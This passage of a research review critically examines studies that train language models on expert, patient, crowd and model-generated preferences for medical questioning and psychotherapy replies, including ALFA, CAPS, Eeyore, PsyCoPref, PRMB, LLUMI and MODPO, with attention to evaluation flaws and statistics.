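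The ablations, in which the team removed parts of the method one at a time, give some support for using all six attributes, but it would be premature to conclude from them which one matters most. Leaving out any one attribute lowered the smaller model's diagnostic accuracy from 87.7% to between 81.8% and 85.1%. The drop was largest when the team left out avoidance of diagnostic bias and smallest when they left out clarity. A model trained only on the three clinical attributes, however, reached 86.1%. Dropping clarity, focus and answerability together therefore lowered accuracy less than dropping any one of them alone, which makes little sense unless chance explains a good part of these differences. Training on the three clinical attributes gave higher accuracy than training on the three general ones, 86.1% to 81.8%, and a slightly higher win rate with the model judge than training on all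 six.

For the expert evaluation, the team used Prolific, a website for finding research participants, to recruit people who said they worked in healthcare. Twelve of the 40 who took a short screening test passed, including four nurses, two pharmacists and two physicians. Two or three of them ranked the questions for each of 100 patients. The coarse model and ALFA with merged policies had the same win rate, 59.4%, and the coarse model came out slightly ahead in the full rankings. So the raters closest to clinicians in this study saw no benefit from splitting the goal into attributes.

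The raters clearly preferred ALFA with merged reward models and PPO. Its win rate was 86.3% with them and 98.0% with GPT-4o as the judge, but its diagnostic accuracy was among the lowest of the ALFA models. Li and colleagues offer two reasons for the mismatch. The simulated patient can answer only from the original forum conversation, so a good question goes unanswered if nobody asked it at the time. And the model that picks the final answer is right only 86.8% of the time even with the complete record. Another possible reason is that raters value thoroughness more than the simulator rewards it, since the paper's example of a top-ranked question from this model asks three things at once. The comparison includes no PPO version of the coarse model, so the high win rate could come entirely from PPO rather than from the attributes.

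Li and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a reliable stand-in for expert judges because its win rates correlated with theirs at 0.99. That correlation covers at most six kinds of question, one of which scored far above the rest. An outlier like that produces a high correlation almost by itself, so the figure is weak evidence that GPT-4o could detect small differences between ALFA and coarse training.

The larger limitation is that no clinician scored questions for clarity or relevance to make ALFA's training data. The label on each pair follows from the instruction given to Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o checked it. The coarse pairs were made the same way. ALFA is therefore modest evidence that dividing a goal into attributes helps, but it does not test whether clinicians' scores on those attributes are good training material.

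Controlled rewriting also avoids the hardest part of combining clinicians' scores, which is weighing attributes that conflict. Each ALFA pair is meant to differ in only one attribute, so neither question should be clearer but less accurate than the other, whereas one real answer can be safer but less empathetic than another. Averaging six models with equal weights then settles the trade-off by default. However, GPT-4o checked only the attribute that was supposed to change, so a question rewritten for focus may also have become clearer or longer.

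Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis*, describe a check for this problem, developed at the Chinese company Tencent. Their method, CAPS, starts from one written criterion, such as citing primary sources, and has a language model invent requests where it might matter. Several models answer each request. A judge that knows the criterion scores how well each answer meets it, and a judge that does not know it scores overall quality. CAPS keeps a request only if answers that meet the criterion are also better overall, by between 0.5 and 2 standard deviations. For each pair it then computes a ratio:

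$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B)}$$

$\Delta_A$ is the gap between the two answers on the criterion, and $\Delta_B$ is the gap in overall quality. The cut-off for the ratio $\Delta_A/\Delta_B$ is 0.6. If one answer is 4 points better on the criterion and 5 points better overall, the ratio is 0.8 and the pair can be kept. If it is 2 points better on the criterion and still 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4 and the pair is dropped, because something else probably explains most of the difference. With equal numbers of pairs, models trained on high-ratio pairs did better than models trained on low-ratio ones. This is more direct evidence than ALFA's for keeping attributes separate.

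The team tested medical pairs on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that grades health answers against criteria written by physicians. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 41.5 before training, 45.3 after DPO on 2,000 CAPS pairs, and 45.2 after DPO on 35,000 human preferences from NVIDIA's general-purpose HelpSteer3. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the scores after the two kinds of training were 47.9 and 47.6. The small set of targeted pairs therefore helped about as much as a general set more than seventeen times its size. But only the CAPS pairs were medical, so the subject matter may explain this result as much as the focus on one criterion does. Each result comes from a single training run. Here too, a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, acted as both judges, so any fault in how it assesses medical answers would affect both scores.

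### Eeyore: a last round with 250 preferences

Some projects use only a small number of professionals' judgements, and only at the end. Liu, Brie and colleagues (2025) built Eeyore, a language model that plays a person with depression so that trainee counsellors can practise on it. They built it because general assistants, which are trained to be positive and supportive, struggle to speak like someone who feels hopeless.

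The team started with Llama 3.1 8B and 3,042 real conversations from forums, counselling sessions and similar sources. GPT-4o generated a psychological profile of each client, listing symptoms, their severity and habits of thought. Six specialists spot-checked these profiles and accepted 85.2% of the extracted traits. The team then used SFT to train the model to reply as the person in a given profile.

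The first round of DPO used no human preferences. The model wrote one reply from the correct profile and another from a profile with 30% of its entries altered, for example by making a severe symptom mild. GPT-4o checked that the first reply fitted the correct profile better. A second filter kept only pairs in which the altered reply was still fairly likely under the correct profile, so that the model would learn from plausible mistakes. Of 4,778 pairs, 1,933 remained.

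For the second round, ten mental health professionals, including experienced counsellors and senior psychology students, chatted with the model. At each turn they saw two replies and chose the one more like a real depressed person with that profile. Of their 317 judgements, 82.0% showed a clear preference, 16.1% rated both replies equally good, and 1.9% rated both equally bad. The team removed uncertain judgements and trained the model on the remaining 250. The professionals gave only an overall preference, although the team later evaluated the model on five separate attributes.

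Fifteen counsellors and advanced students then talked to the finished Eeyore model and to two other simulated patients, both running on the much larger GPT-4o. They rated how well each avoided sounding like an AI, how authentic its language and its thought patterns were, how subtly it expressed emotion, and how well it kept to its profile. Eeyore had the highest average rating on all five, though with so few raters some of the differences were not statistically significant.

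Liu and colleagues never compared the model before and after the last round, or with any other stage left out, so it is unknown how much the 250 preferences contributed. They explain that expert evaluation was too expensive to repeat for each version and that their automatic evaluation was too insensitive to replace it. In the automatic evaluation, a language model interviewed each simulated patient and rated how well the patient matched its profile. All three received average scores between 4.2 and 4.5 out of 5, even though the human experts could tell them apart.

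## PsyCoPref: counselling preferences compared with general preference data

In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills*, Zhang, Eack and Chen (2026) trained models to respond as the therapist, whereas Eeyore plays the client. Most transcripts of real sessions, the obvious training material, are confidential. The therapists in the available transcripts also differ in training and experience, so their replies are not always worth imitating.

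The team wrote a set of principles for judging a therapist's reply to a client and used them to build PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 pairs of replies (called PsychoCounsel-Preference in a 2025 version of the paper). A language model, rather than therapists, scored the replies on several attributes based on these principles, and the scores determined a single preferred reply in each pair. Two experts checked the resulting labels on a sample of 200 pairs.

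### What the expert check can show

One expert chose the same reply as the dataset on 184 of the 200 pairs, and the other expert did so on 170, an average of 88.5%. The two experts agreed with each other on 174 pairs (87%), about as often as each agreed with the dataset.

These totals imply that both experts agreed with the label on 164 pairs, split on 26, and both rejected it on 10. If their disagreements with the label had been unrelated, they would have both rejected only two or three pairs. Most of the 10 therefore probably reflect a view that the experts share and the scoring model doesn't capture. A larger check could have looked for a pattern in such cases, such as whether the model tends to give higher scores to replies that reassure the client too quickly.

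Whether the 88.5% agreement would hold beyond the sample depends on how far apart the two replies' scores are. Almost any therapist can pick the better reply when the other is plainly bad, so pairs with wide gaps produce high agreement even if the scores are unreliable for replies of similar quality. Filtering out contested pairs also raised agreement in HelpSteer2. For PsyCoPref's experts, kappa would be about 0.74 if each reply was equally likely to be preferred. That figure should be compared with those for filtered pairs, and it is not evidence that counselling experts agree more than ordinary raters do.

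The check also tested only whether experts agreed with the model about which reply was better. An expert can agree with that choice while thinking that the model scored both replies wrongly on half the principles. Anyone who wanted to reuse the separate scores, for instance to give safety more weight, would need experts to check each score.

### Adding counselling pairs to a general reward model

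Zhang and colleagues measured what counselling data adds by training reward models on the general-purpose HelpSteer2 alone and on HelpSteer2 plus PsyCoPref. They compared the models' accuracy (the share of pairs ranked correctly) and calibration. When a well-calibrated reward model gives a reply an 80% chance of being preferred, that reply is preferred in about 80% of such cases. Calibration matters in reinforcement learning because the size of the reward affects training, and an overconfident reward model strongly reinforces replies that are only slightly better. Zhang and colleagues conclude from these experiments and from the counselling models they trained that PsyCoPref is an excellent resource for teaching counselling skills.

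With this design, any gain on counselling pairs could have several explanations. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 pairs, so adding PsyCoPref roughly quadruples the training data. It also adds a new subject and a new standard of judgement. The labels in PsyCoPref's own test set come from the same scoring procedure as those in the added training data, so a reward model can gain accuracy there by learning the scoring model's tendencies, including any that the two experts would reject.

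A better control would keep the client messages and replies and have the same language model relabel them for general helpfulness. A reward model trained on those labels would do worse if the benefit comes from the principles, and just as well if it comes from training on counselling conversations.

### How general reward models do on counselling

An independent benchmark gives some idea of how much room there is for counselling data to help. In *PRMB*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 16 general-purpose reward models and model judges on cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that works on a client's habits of thought and behaviour. They collected 118 six-session cases from the American Psychological Association's website, textbooks and a synthetic dataset. At almost 14,000 points in these cases, a model received the latest exchange and a summary of the therapy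 so far, and had to identify the best next reply.

The preferred reply was always the counsellor's own line from the case. For the rejected replies, Zhou and colleagues had ten language models write responses with a subtle fault, drawn from 21 kinds of bad experience that therapy clients have reported, such as feeling judged or losing hope. They dropped replies of unusual length and, for the pairs, those that were obviously poor. The labels therefore come from how the team built the pairs. Three licensed CBT practitioners chose between the replies in 200 random pairs and agreed with the labels on 86%, 92% and 94% of them, rates similar to those of PsyCoPref's experts.

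The benchmark has two tests. In one, the model compares the counsellor's reply with a single faulty one. In the other, it has to pick the counsellor's reply out of five.

| Model | Type | Two replies | Five replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | Reward model | 86.5% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | Model judge | 83.7% | 62.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, on Qwen3 8B | Reward model | 83.7% | 60.9% |
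| DeepSeek V3.2 | Model judge | 78.0% | 73.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, on Llama 3.1 8B | Reward model | 73.1% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Model judge | 65.1% | 40.0% |

When comparing pairs of replies, the best general reward model matched the labels about as often as the practitioner who agreed with them least. This suggests that a reward model can learn a good deal about telling a sound counselling reply from a subtly faulty one without any counselling preference data. However, every faulty reply was written by a language model instructed to introduce faults, and some may be recognisable by their style.

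Zhou and colleagues take the lower scores with five replies as a sign that pairwise tests overstate how well reward models work. Much of the drop is expected, though, because picking the best of five replies requires four correct comparisons. A model that is right on 86.5% of pairs would rank the best reply above the other four only 56% of the time if its errors were independent, and the best reward model did so 67% of the time. The concern still matters in practice because developers often have a model write many replies and keep the one with the highest reward, and each additional reply is another chance for a faulty one to be chosen.

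Domain knowledge did help these judges, without any ratings. When Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini relevant CBT material to consult, its accuracy rose from 83.7% to 85.8% on pairs and from 62.7% to 65.8% with five replies. Llama 3.2 3B gained more, rising from 40.0% to 48.1% with five replies. Showing the judges two worked examples of preferences lowered their accuracy slightly.

The choice of starting model can matter more than either. The two Skywork reward models in the table are from the same series and are the same size, yet their scores on pairs differ by more than 10 points. A gain is therefore hard to attribute to counselling data unless the reward models being compared start from the same base.

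Six of the stronger models averaged 85.8% accuracy on pairs where the fault was a therapist's misbehaviour, such as judging or belittling the client, and 79.4% where it was the treatment's effect on the client, such as more problems after therapy or a loss of motivation. The models have more room to improve on the second kind of fault, which a reader has to foresee, whereas belittling is visible in a single sentence. If therapists' judgements add anything that general preferences lack, these slower harms are a reasonable place to look for it. None of the 16 models had been trained on PsyCoPref, so the benchmark results don't show whether training on its pairs would help.

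Zhou and colleagues also tested whether their ranking of reward models predicts how well the models choose replies. They had four language models write 16 replies to each new prompt, used each reward model to select the reply it scored highest, and measured how closely the selected replies resembled the counsellor's actual reply. The ranking from the CBT benchmark correlated with the results at 0.70, and the ranking from RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, at 0.63. The reported p-values imply that only about nine reward models were included, too few to tell the two correlations apart. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that resemblance to one counsellor's wording is a rough measure of quality.

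### From a reward model to a counselling model

Zhang and colleagues' best model, built on Llama 3 8B and trained on PsyCoPref, reached a win rate of 87% against GPT-4o. That is a high rate for a model small enough to run on one graphics processor, and it suggests that preference training can strongly change how a model replies to a client.

The win rate against GPT-4o is weaker evidence about the quality of the counselling. The model was trained to write replies that score well on the team's principles, and GPT-4o was not. If an evaluation rewards the same principles, a high win rate mostly confirms that the training worked. The result also depends on the judge, as the gap between GPT-4o's and the human raters' verdicts on ALFA showed. To test the quality of the counselling, therapists outside the project would need to compare the replies without knowing their source, preferably over whole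 conversations, because a reply that reads well on its own can still take a session in the wrong direction.

### LLUMI: votes from an online community

In *LLUMI*, Kim, Ajit and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling-style model without clinicians. LLUMI is a writing assistant for people who answer posts in r/SuicideWatch, a moderated Reddit forum where people in crisis seek support. It is meant to run on a community's own computers, so that nobody has to send such posts to an outside company. One version drafts replies, and another revises replies written by a person. Both start from Mistral 7B, an older open model.

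Reddit users vote comments up or down, and Kim and colleagues treated the difference between upvotes and downvotes as a measure of how supportive a comment is. From more than 310,000 comments they built training data for the drafting version in three stages:

1. For SFT, they took up to three of the highest-scoring comments on each post, 42,503 in all.
2. For a first round of DPO, they paired comments from the top 2% with comments from the bottom 15% in the same thread, at least 15 points apart. They also paired popular comments with the SFT model's own replies, which served as the rejected answers. This gave 4,390 pairs.
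3. For a second round of DPO, they asked people on Prolific, the recruitment website that the ALFA team also used, to rate 840 replies from 1 to 5 on readability, empathy, connection, actionability and safety. They averaged the five scores and preferred the reply with the higher average, which gave 675 pairs.

The last stage uses multi-attribute feedback from lay raters, with each attribute weighted equally. Even in a forum about suicide, a reply that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would therefore beat a reply that scored 4 for everything, with an average of 4.2 against 4.

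Kim and colleagues write that upvotes can reflect a comment's visibility, its style or what feels good to bystanders, and may not show what helps the person in distress. They recommend combining votes with direct human evaluation and expert review.

The same Prolific ratings were also used to evaluate the model after the first round of DPO. Raters compared its replies with Reddit users' comments and with replies from GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model.

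| Attribute | Reddit comments | GPT-5-nano | LLUMI, first DPO round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readability | 3.68 | 4.62 | 4.50 |
| Empathy | 2.93 | 4.27 | 4.36 |
| Connection | 2.69 | 3.87 | 3.98 |
| Actionability | 2.28 | 4.39 | 4.04 |
| Safety | 3.15 | 4.52 | 4.47 |

In new ratings on other posts after the second round, LLUMI's deficit to GPT-5-nano on actionability shrank from 0.35 to 0.08 points, probably because LLUMI had been trained on ratings that included that attribute. Its lead on empathy and connection stayed about the same. Its deficit on safety, the attribute that matters most in this forum, went from 0.05 to 0.10 points, a difference too small to be statistically significant, but there was no visible improvement.

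Reddit comments scored lowest in the table, although votes on such comments supplied most of the training signal. An automatic classifier also rated LLUMI's replies as much more formal (0.98) than Reddit comments (0.53) or GPT-5-nano's replies (0.63). After the second round, LLUMI's replies averaged 331 words, more than twice as long as GPT-5-nano's. These differences make it doubtful that LLUMI learned its style from the Reddit community. The polish that raters liked may come from Mistral 7B's earlier general training as an assistant. Kim and colleagues did not test Mistral before their own training, so it is unknown how much the votes contributed.

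GPT-5-nano wrote the model answers for the version that revises comments, and users' votes played no direct part. It was instructed to use a warm, unclinical tone and not to suggest any crisis hotline. Raters preferred LLUMI's revision to the original comment in 82.0% of 211 comparisons, and GPT-5-nano's in 85.4% of 213. A clinician might well object to ruling out hotlines in every reply to a suicidal person. The raters were asked only which text they preferred and whether the revision kept the original's content and style, so the results were unlikely to reflect such an objection.

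### The same quality band, according to a model judge

To see whether LLUMI could handle questions from outside Reddit, Kim and colleagues gave the drafting version 100 questions from CounselBench, a counselling benchmark that mental health professionals helped build. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The scores for the other models come from the benchmark's original paper.

| Model | Overall | Empathy | Specificity | Unsolicited medical advice |
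|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLUMI (7B) | 4.74 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4 | 4.57 | 4.82 | 4.25 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.89 | 4.80 | 4.88 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.00 | 4.99 | 5.00 | 0.01 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that a 7-billion-parameter model trained purely on community feedback reaches the "same quality band" as much larger general-purpose models. "Purely" is an overstatement, since the drafting version's full training includes the crowdworkers' ratings. The larger models are also old by 2026 standards.

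The bigger difficulty is that the judge gives Llama 3.3 a perfect overall score on all 100 answers, so no model can score higher. Model judges also tend to rate counselling answers more generously than professionals do. A therapist may rank answers far apart even when the judge scores them all between 4.57 and 5.00.

As the last column shows, GPT-4.1 flagged unsolicited medical advice about ten times as often in LLUMI's answers as in those of GPT-4 or Llama 3.3. People on a forum commonly tell each other what treatment worked for them, so a model trained on popular comments could easily learn to do the same. Neither the votes nor the five attributes that the crowdworkers rated measure such advice separately. Mental health professionals do treat it as a fault, but it can't be detected from the overall score of 4.74 and is visible here only because the benchmark scores it separately.

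### Clinicians, subject matter or the judge's taste

Clinicians' ratings can't explain either model's success, because neither model was trained on any. Zhang and colleagues' experts checked model-generated labels, and Kim and colleagues relied on Reddit users and crowdworkers. Professional knowledge entered PsyCoPref mainly through its principles. This may be an efficient use of that knowledge, since a principle can be applied to 36,000 pairs, while an expert can rate perhaps a hundred in an afternoon. But researchers have to show that the principles, and not merely the counselling conversations, explain the model's success.

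Subject matter is a more plausible explanation, because both projects trained on messages from people seeking emotional support. But the general reward models' results on CBT suggest that models already have much of the necessary judgement without special training. The judge's preferences could explain much of the rest. Crowdworkers and GPT-4.1 both rated long, warm and well-organised replies highly, and a model can learn to write such replies without getting better at counselling.

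An experiment to separate these explanations would start with one set of client messages and replies. Therapists, a language model given the principles, and general raters would each label all the pairs, and the same base model would be trained separately on each set of labels. Therapists who had not done any of the labelling would then judge the resulting models blind.

A developer can use PsyCoPref's expert check to guess how much the training data would change if a therapist labelled it instead of the scoring model. Of the 200 labels checked, one expert would reverse 16 of the model's choices and the other would reverse 30. The two experts disagreed with each other on 26. On pairs like these, switching from one therapist to another would change the training data about as much as switching from the model to a therapist.

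## Patients' rankings on six therapeutic criteria, checked by clinicians

A therapist can tell whether a reply follows good practice, but only the person who receives it knows whether it felt warm or condescending. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) therefore started from patients' preferences and used clinicians only to check the finished model. The researchers also measured the safety of a model trained on empathy alone.

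The team surveyed 335 people who had experienced a mental health disorder in the previous two years. Of these, 124 were students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and 211 came from Prolific, the recruitment website. The questionnaire covered diagnoses, symptoms, treatment and attitudes to AI, and asked people to rank five qualities by how much they mattered in therapy:

- Empathy: the reply acknowledges the client's feelings and responds with compassion.
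- Active listening: the reply takes up what the client actually wrote.
- Support for self-motivated change: the reply helps clients find their own reasons to change, as in the counselling method called motivational interviewing.
- Trust and rapport: the reply helps to build a working relationship.
- Autonomy: the reply leaves decisions to the client.

The researchers added safety as a sixth criterion, which covers preventing harm, recognising a crisis and staying within the limits of one's competence. They included it because clinical practice requires it, whether or not patients list it as a preference.

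### GPT-5 ranked the replies in the patients' place

The client messages came from an existing collection of Reddit posts by people seeking mental health support. After removing duplicates, the team had 2,979 posts averaging about 183 characters. They kept 600 for testing and used 2,379 for training. Mistral 7B, the same small open model used for LLUMI, generated five replies to each training post, or 11,895 in all.

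OpenAI's GPT-5, rather than the 335 people surveyed, ranked the replies for the training data. It played patients from written profiles that the team based on the survey answers. From the respondents whose answers were complete and consistent, the team chose a diverse group of 150, then assigned 100 profiles to training and 50 to testing. Each profile gives the person's age, gender, ethnicity, diagnoses and views on AI, along with importance ratings such as 4.0 out of 5 for empathy and 4.5 for autonomy. For each training post, GPT-5 played 50 of the 100 training patients and, as each patient, ranked the five replies separately on every criterion. This produced about 119,000 rankings per criterion, far more than a panel of real patients could supply at a reasonable cost.

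To combine the 50 rankings, the team gave a reply 10 points for each first place, 5 for second, 0 for third, −5 for fourth and −10 for last. The highest-scoring reply became the preferred answer and the lowest-scoring became the rejected answer. A reply that 30 simulated patients rank first and 20 rank last gets 100 points, while one that all 50 rank second gets 250. The rule favours replies that everyone finds acceptable over replies that suit some patients very well and others badly. This is an odd choice for a project on personalized therapy, because everyone who uses the resulting model gets the same compromise between patients.

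These points are separate from the weights on the criteria. A respondent's ranking of empathy or autonomy went into the profile, where it could influence how GPT-5 judged replies. It did not affect the weights in the first experiment, which the team set to 0.5 each for empathy and safety.

In the study's results, "patient preferences" are GPT-5's guesses at what a person with a given profile would prefer. Clinicians and crowdworkers provided the human checks. The study could also have asked some respondents to rank a few replies themselves and compared their rankings with the ones GPT-5 produced in their name.

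### How multi-objective DPO works

Standard DPO accepts one preference per pair of responses, but the team had up to six, which sometimes conflicted, so they used multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO). *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced MODPO to maximise a weighted sum of rewards without reinforcement learning.

First, developers pick one criterion as the anchor and train a reward model for each of the others. Beikzadeh and colleagues used empathy as the anchor. They trained one reward model per criterion, each a version of RoBERTa-large, a small, older model for classifying text. The models ranked 81% to 93% of validation pairs correctly, depending on the criterion. Each pair contains the best and worst of five replies, so these are the easiest comparisons in the data.

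The language model then trains on the anchor's pairs, with a correction for the other criteria. The derivation follows the one for DPO. As before, $s(x,y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of an answer. For the best possible model, the weighted sum of all the rewards satisfies

$$\sum_j w_j\, r_j(x,y) = \beta\, s(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Solving for the reward of the anchor criterion, $k$, gives

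$$r_k(x,y) = \frac{1}{w_k}\Big(\beta\, s(x,y) - \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\, r_j(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x)\Big)$$

Putting this into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z(x)$, as in DPO. Replacing the other true rewards with the trained reward models $r_{\phi,j}$ gives the MODPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MODPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D_k}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{w_k}\big(s_\theta(x,y_w)-s_\theta(x,y_l)\big) - \frac{1}{w_k}\sum_{j\neq k} w_j\big(r_{\phi,j}(x,y_w)-r_{\phi,j}(x,y_l)\big)\Big)\Big]$$

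Here $D_k$ is the set of pairs for the anchor criterion, and $y_w$ is the reply that won on that criterion. The second term inside the logistic function is the margin. If the anchor has all the weight, the margin disappears and the formula becomes the ordinary DPO loss.

Suppose empathy is the anchor, safety is the only other criterion, both weights are 0.5 and $\beta$ is 0.1. One reply's empathy reward is 1 higher than the other's, so about 73% of raters would prefer it on empathy. Before training, $s_\theta$ is 0 for both replies, so only the margin affects the loss. If the safety model scores the more empathetic reply 2 points lower, the input to the logistic function is −(1/0.5) × 0.5 × (−2) = 2, and the loss is 0.13.

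| Safety score of the more empathetic reply | Loss at the start | Strength of the first push towards it (0 to 1) | Its gain in log-probability over the other reply, at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 lower | 0.13 | 0.12 | −5 |
| Equal | 0.69 | 0.50 | 5 |
| 2 higher | 2.13 | 0.88 | 15 |

The last column comes from the first equation above. With a safety gap of −2, the weighted sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−2) = −0.5, and dividing by $\beta$ gives −5. A fully trained model would therefore shift towards the safer reply, even though every pair it trained on was labelled for empathy. Ordinary DPO on the same pairs would shift the model by 10 towards the more empathetic reply, whatever that reply's safety score.

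The formula lets a large enough gain in empathy outweigh a loss in safety, although Beikzadeh and colleagues describe safety as a hard constraint and write that their models cannot gain on patient preferences by compromising it. If the empathy gap in the example were 3 instead of 1, the weighted sum would be 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.5, and training would favour the less safe reply. Setting a minimum for safety, as in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, would come closer to the constraint they describe.

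A reward model can also influence training more than its nominal weight implies, because when its criterion is easy to predict, its scores for different replies tend to be far apart.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested MODPO on 10,000 answers to provocative prompts, which people had judged separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In a controlled version, they replaced the human judgements with scores from two existing reward models so that they could measure the results with the same models. MODPO balanced the two goals at least as well as reinforcement learning, and training one model took 4.0 hours of graphics-processor time instead of 13.8. Reinforcement learning did slightly better on harmlessness. They suggest that a model can easily become harmless by refusing to answer, and this concern also applies to any safety score in counselling. They used no human evaluators, and they acknowledge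 that people's preferences may not add up linearly, although the weighted sum assumes they do.

### The trade-off between empathy and safety

In their first experiment, Beikzadeh and colleagues used only empathy and safety, and compared seven models:

- untrained Mistral 7B
- GPT-4o, OpenAI's much larger general-purpose model, without further training
- SFT on the most empathetic replies
- DPO on the empathy pairs
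- MODPO, with equal weights on empathy and safety
- a merged model, made by averaging the parameters of one DPO model trained on empathy and another trained on safety
- "joint-loss" DPO, the team's own variant, which takes a separate pair for each criterion and adds up the weighted differences inside a single logistic function

All five trained models started from Mistral 7B. For each pair of models and each of the 600 test posts, GPT-5 simulated the 50 test patients and chose the better of two replies, first on empathy and then on safety. Half the simulated patients saw the replies in one order and half in the other. The model chosen by the majority won that post. A model's score is the share of posts it won, averaged over its six opponents.

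| Training | Average win rate on empathy | Average win rate on safety |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on empathy alone | 93.6% | 47.8% |
| MODPO on empathy and safety | 77.6% | 62.6% |

Each safety score is a model's win rate against the other models. With seven models all compared with each other, the win rates average 50% if there are no ties, so the model trained only on empathy, at 47.8%, was close to the middle of this group. The scores don't measure how often a model's replies were unsafe, for example because it missed a suicidal client or gave dangerous advice.

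Adding safety as a second goal lowered the empathy score by 16.0 points and raised the safety score by 14.8 points. The two scores average 70.7% for the empathy-only model and 70.1% for MODPO, so the models are practically tied under the equal weights used in training, although the team calls MODPO's balance superior. MODPO is better if safety deserves more weight than empathy or must reach some minimum, and most clinicians would probably accept one of those conditions.

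Beikzadeh and colleagues concluded that MODPO was the best method and that training on the criteria together worked better than merging separately trained models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues had also found MODPO better than merging in their controlled test. In ALFA, by contrast, merged policies had the highest diagnostic accuracy. The results may differ because each of ALFA's pairs targeted a single attribute, so its six models were less likely to conflict than models trained separately for empathy and safety.

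GPT-5 also produced both the training labels and the test judgments. The test patients were different from the training patients, but GPT-5 simulated them all. Part of the 93.6% must therefore reflect how well a small model can learn which responses GPT-5 rates as empathetic.

### Therapeutic criteria against general principles of communication

The second experiment tested whether criteria specific to therapy work better than general ones. One model was trained with MODPO on all six criteria. Another was trained on safety plus four principles adapted to therapy from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers in a cooperative conversation say as much as necessary, tell the truth, stay relevant and express themselves clearly. Both models were trained with the same posts, simulated patients and method. This comes close to the control that was missing for PsyCoPref, where the criteria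 and the conversations changed at the same time.

The team trained a third model on safety and four therapeutic criteria to check that the number of criteria did not decide the outcome. They left out active listening because its preference pairs overlapped heavily with those of the other criteria. The comparison also included a fourth model, untrained Mistral 7B. GPT-5 again played the 50 test patients, but this time it chose the reply it preferred overall.

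The six-criteria model beat untrained Mistral on 99.3% of posts and the general-principles model on 65.5%. Its average preference rate was 74.1%, compared with 56.9% for the general-principles model. The "17.2%" in the paper's abstract is the difference between these averages in percentage points. Each average includes a comparison with untrained Mistral, which barely distinguishes the trained models, so the direct result of 65.5% to about 34.5% is a better measure of the difference. If ties were rare and every trained model nearly always beat Mistral, the same figures imply that the model with four therapeutic criteria beat the general-principles model on a little over 60% of posts. The number of criteria therefore explains little of the six-criteria model's advantage.

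The team also takes the 74.1% to mean that about a quarter of the model's replies fall short of patients' preferences. That doesn't follow, since a reply can lose to another good one and still be what the patient wanted.

A bigger concern is that the test favoured the therapeutic criteria. Every profile that GPT-5 acted out listed how important empathy, active listening, self-motivated change, trust and autonomy were to that person. None of Grice's principles appeared there. GPT-5 judged the replies with a list in front of it that closely matched one model's training goals. A fairer test would use profiles without that list, or real patients who had never seen it.

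### What the clinicians compared

Six licensed clinicians with active practices, including psychologists, social workers and family therapists, then judged replies to 100 of the test posts. Each earned $300 an hour. For each post, they saw one reply from untrained Mistral and one from the six-criteria model, side by side in random order, without knowing which was which. They chose the better reply, or declared a tie, on each of the six criteria and overall.

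The clinicians preferred the trained model on all seven questions, including 85% of the time on empathy. Their overall preference was weaker. GPT-5's choice matched the clinicians' majority on 70.3% of posts, excluding ties. The team had picked the 100 posts to reflect GPT-5's choices on the full set, where it preferred the trained model almost every time, so its agreement rate with the clinicians is close to the share of posts on which they preferred that model. The clinicians therefore chose the trained model roughly 70% of the time, compared with 99.3% for the simulated patients.

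For the same reason, the 70.3% is poor evidence that GPT-5 can stand in for a clinician. A program that picked the trained model every time, without reading anything, would have scored about as well. Beikzadeh and colleagues point out that individual clinicians did worse, matching the majority of their colleagues on only 65.5% of posts. The gap reflects disagreement among the clinicians more than GPT-5's skill. If a clinician and that majority each independently chose the trained model 70% of the time, they would agree on 58% of posts by chance.

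GPT-5's simulated patients rated safety as much less improved than empathy. They judged the trained model's reply safer on about 54% of the posts and untrained Mistral's safer on about 46%. Safety may have had less influence because it was now one of six criteria instead of one of two. Standard assistant advice, such as suggesting professional help, may also be hard to make safer, even when it sounds cold.

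The clinicians compared the trained model only with the same model before this training. They saw no replies from the empathy-only model, the merged model or the one trained on Grice's principles. Their judgments support the view that the training improved the model's counselling replies. They don't show whether training on several criteria works better than training on one, a comparison only GPT-5 judged, or whether therapeutic criteria work better than general ones.

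Crowdworkers on Prolific made the same comparison between trained and untrained replies on 200 posts, with ten people judging each post. They also preferred the trained model on all seven questions. Clinicians and crowdworkers therefore agreed on which model was better, but this was an easy comparison. They would be more likely to disagree about two trained models, one warmer and one more cautious. Only crowdworkers compared two trained models, with 18 people judging replies from the six-criteria model and the general-principles model on each of 100 posts.

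### Patients or clinicians as judges

One reason to ask patients is that some criteria describe their own experience. Clients can report whether a reply earned their trust, which a clinician can only predict. Patients also want different things, depending on their background and circumstances, and a panel of six professionals can hardly represent them all. What patients value can also be good for them. Beikzadeh and colleagues cite an analysis of 82 samples, with 6,138 clients, in which empathetic therapists had better outcomes.

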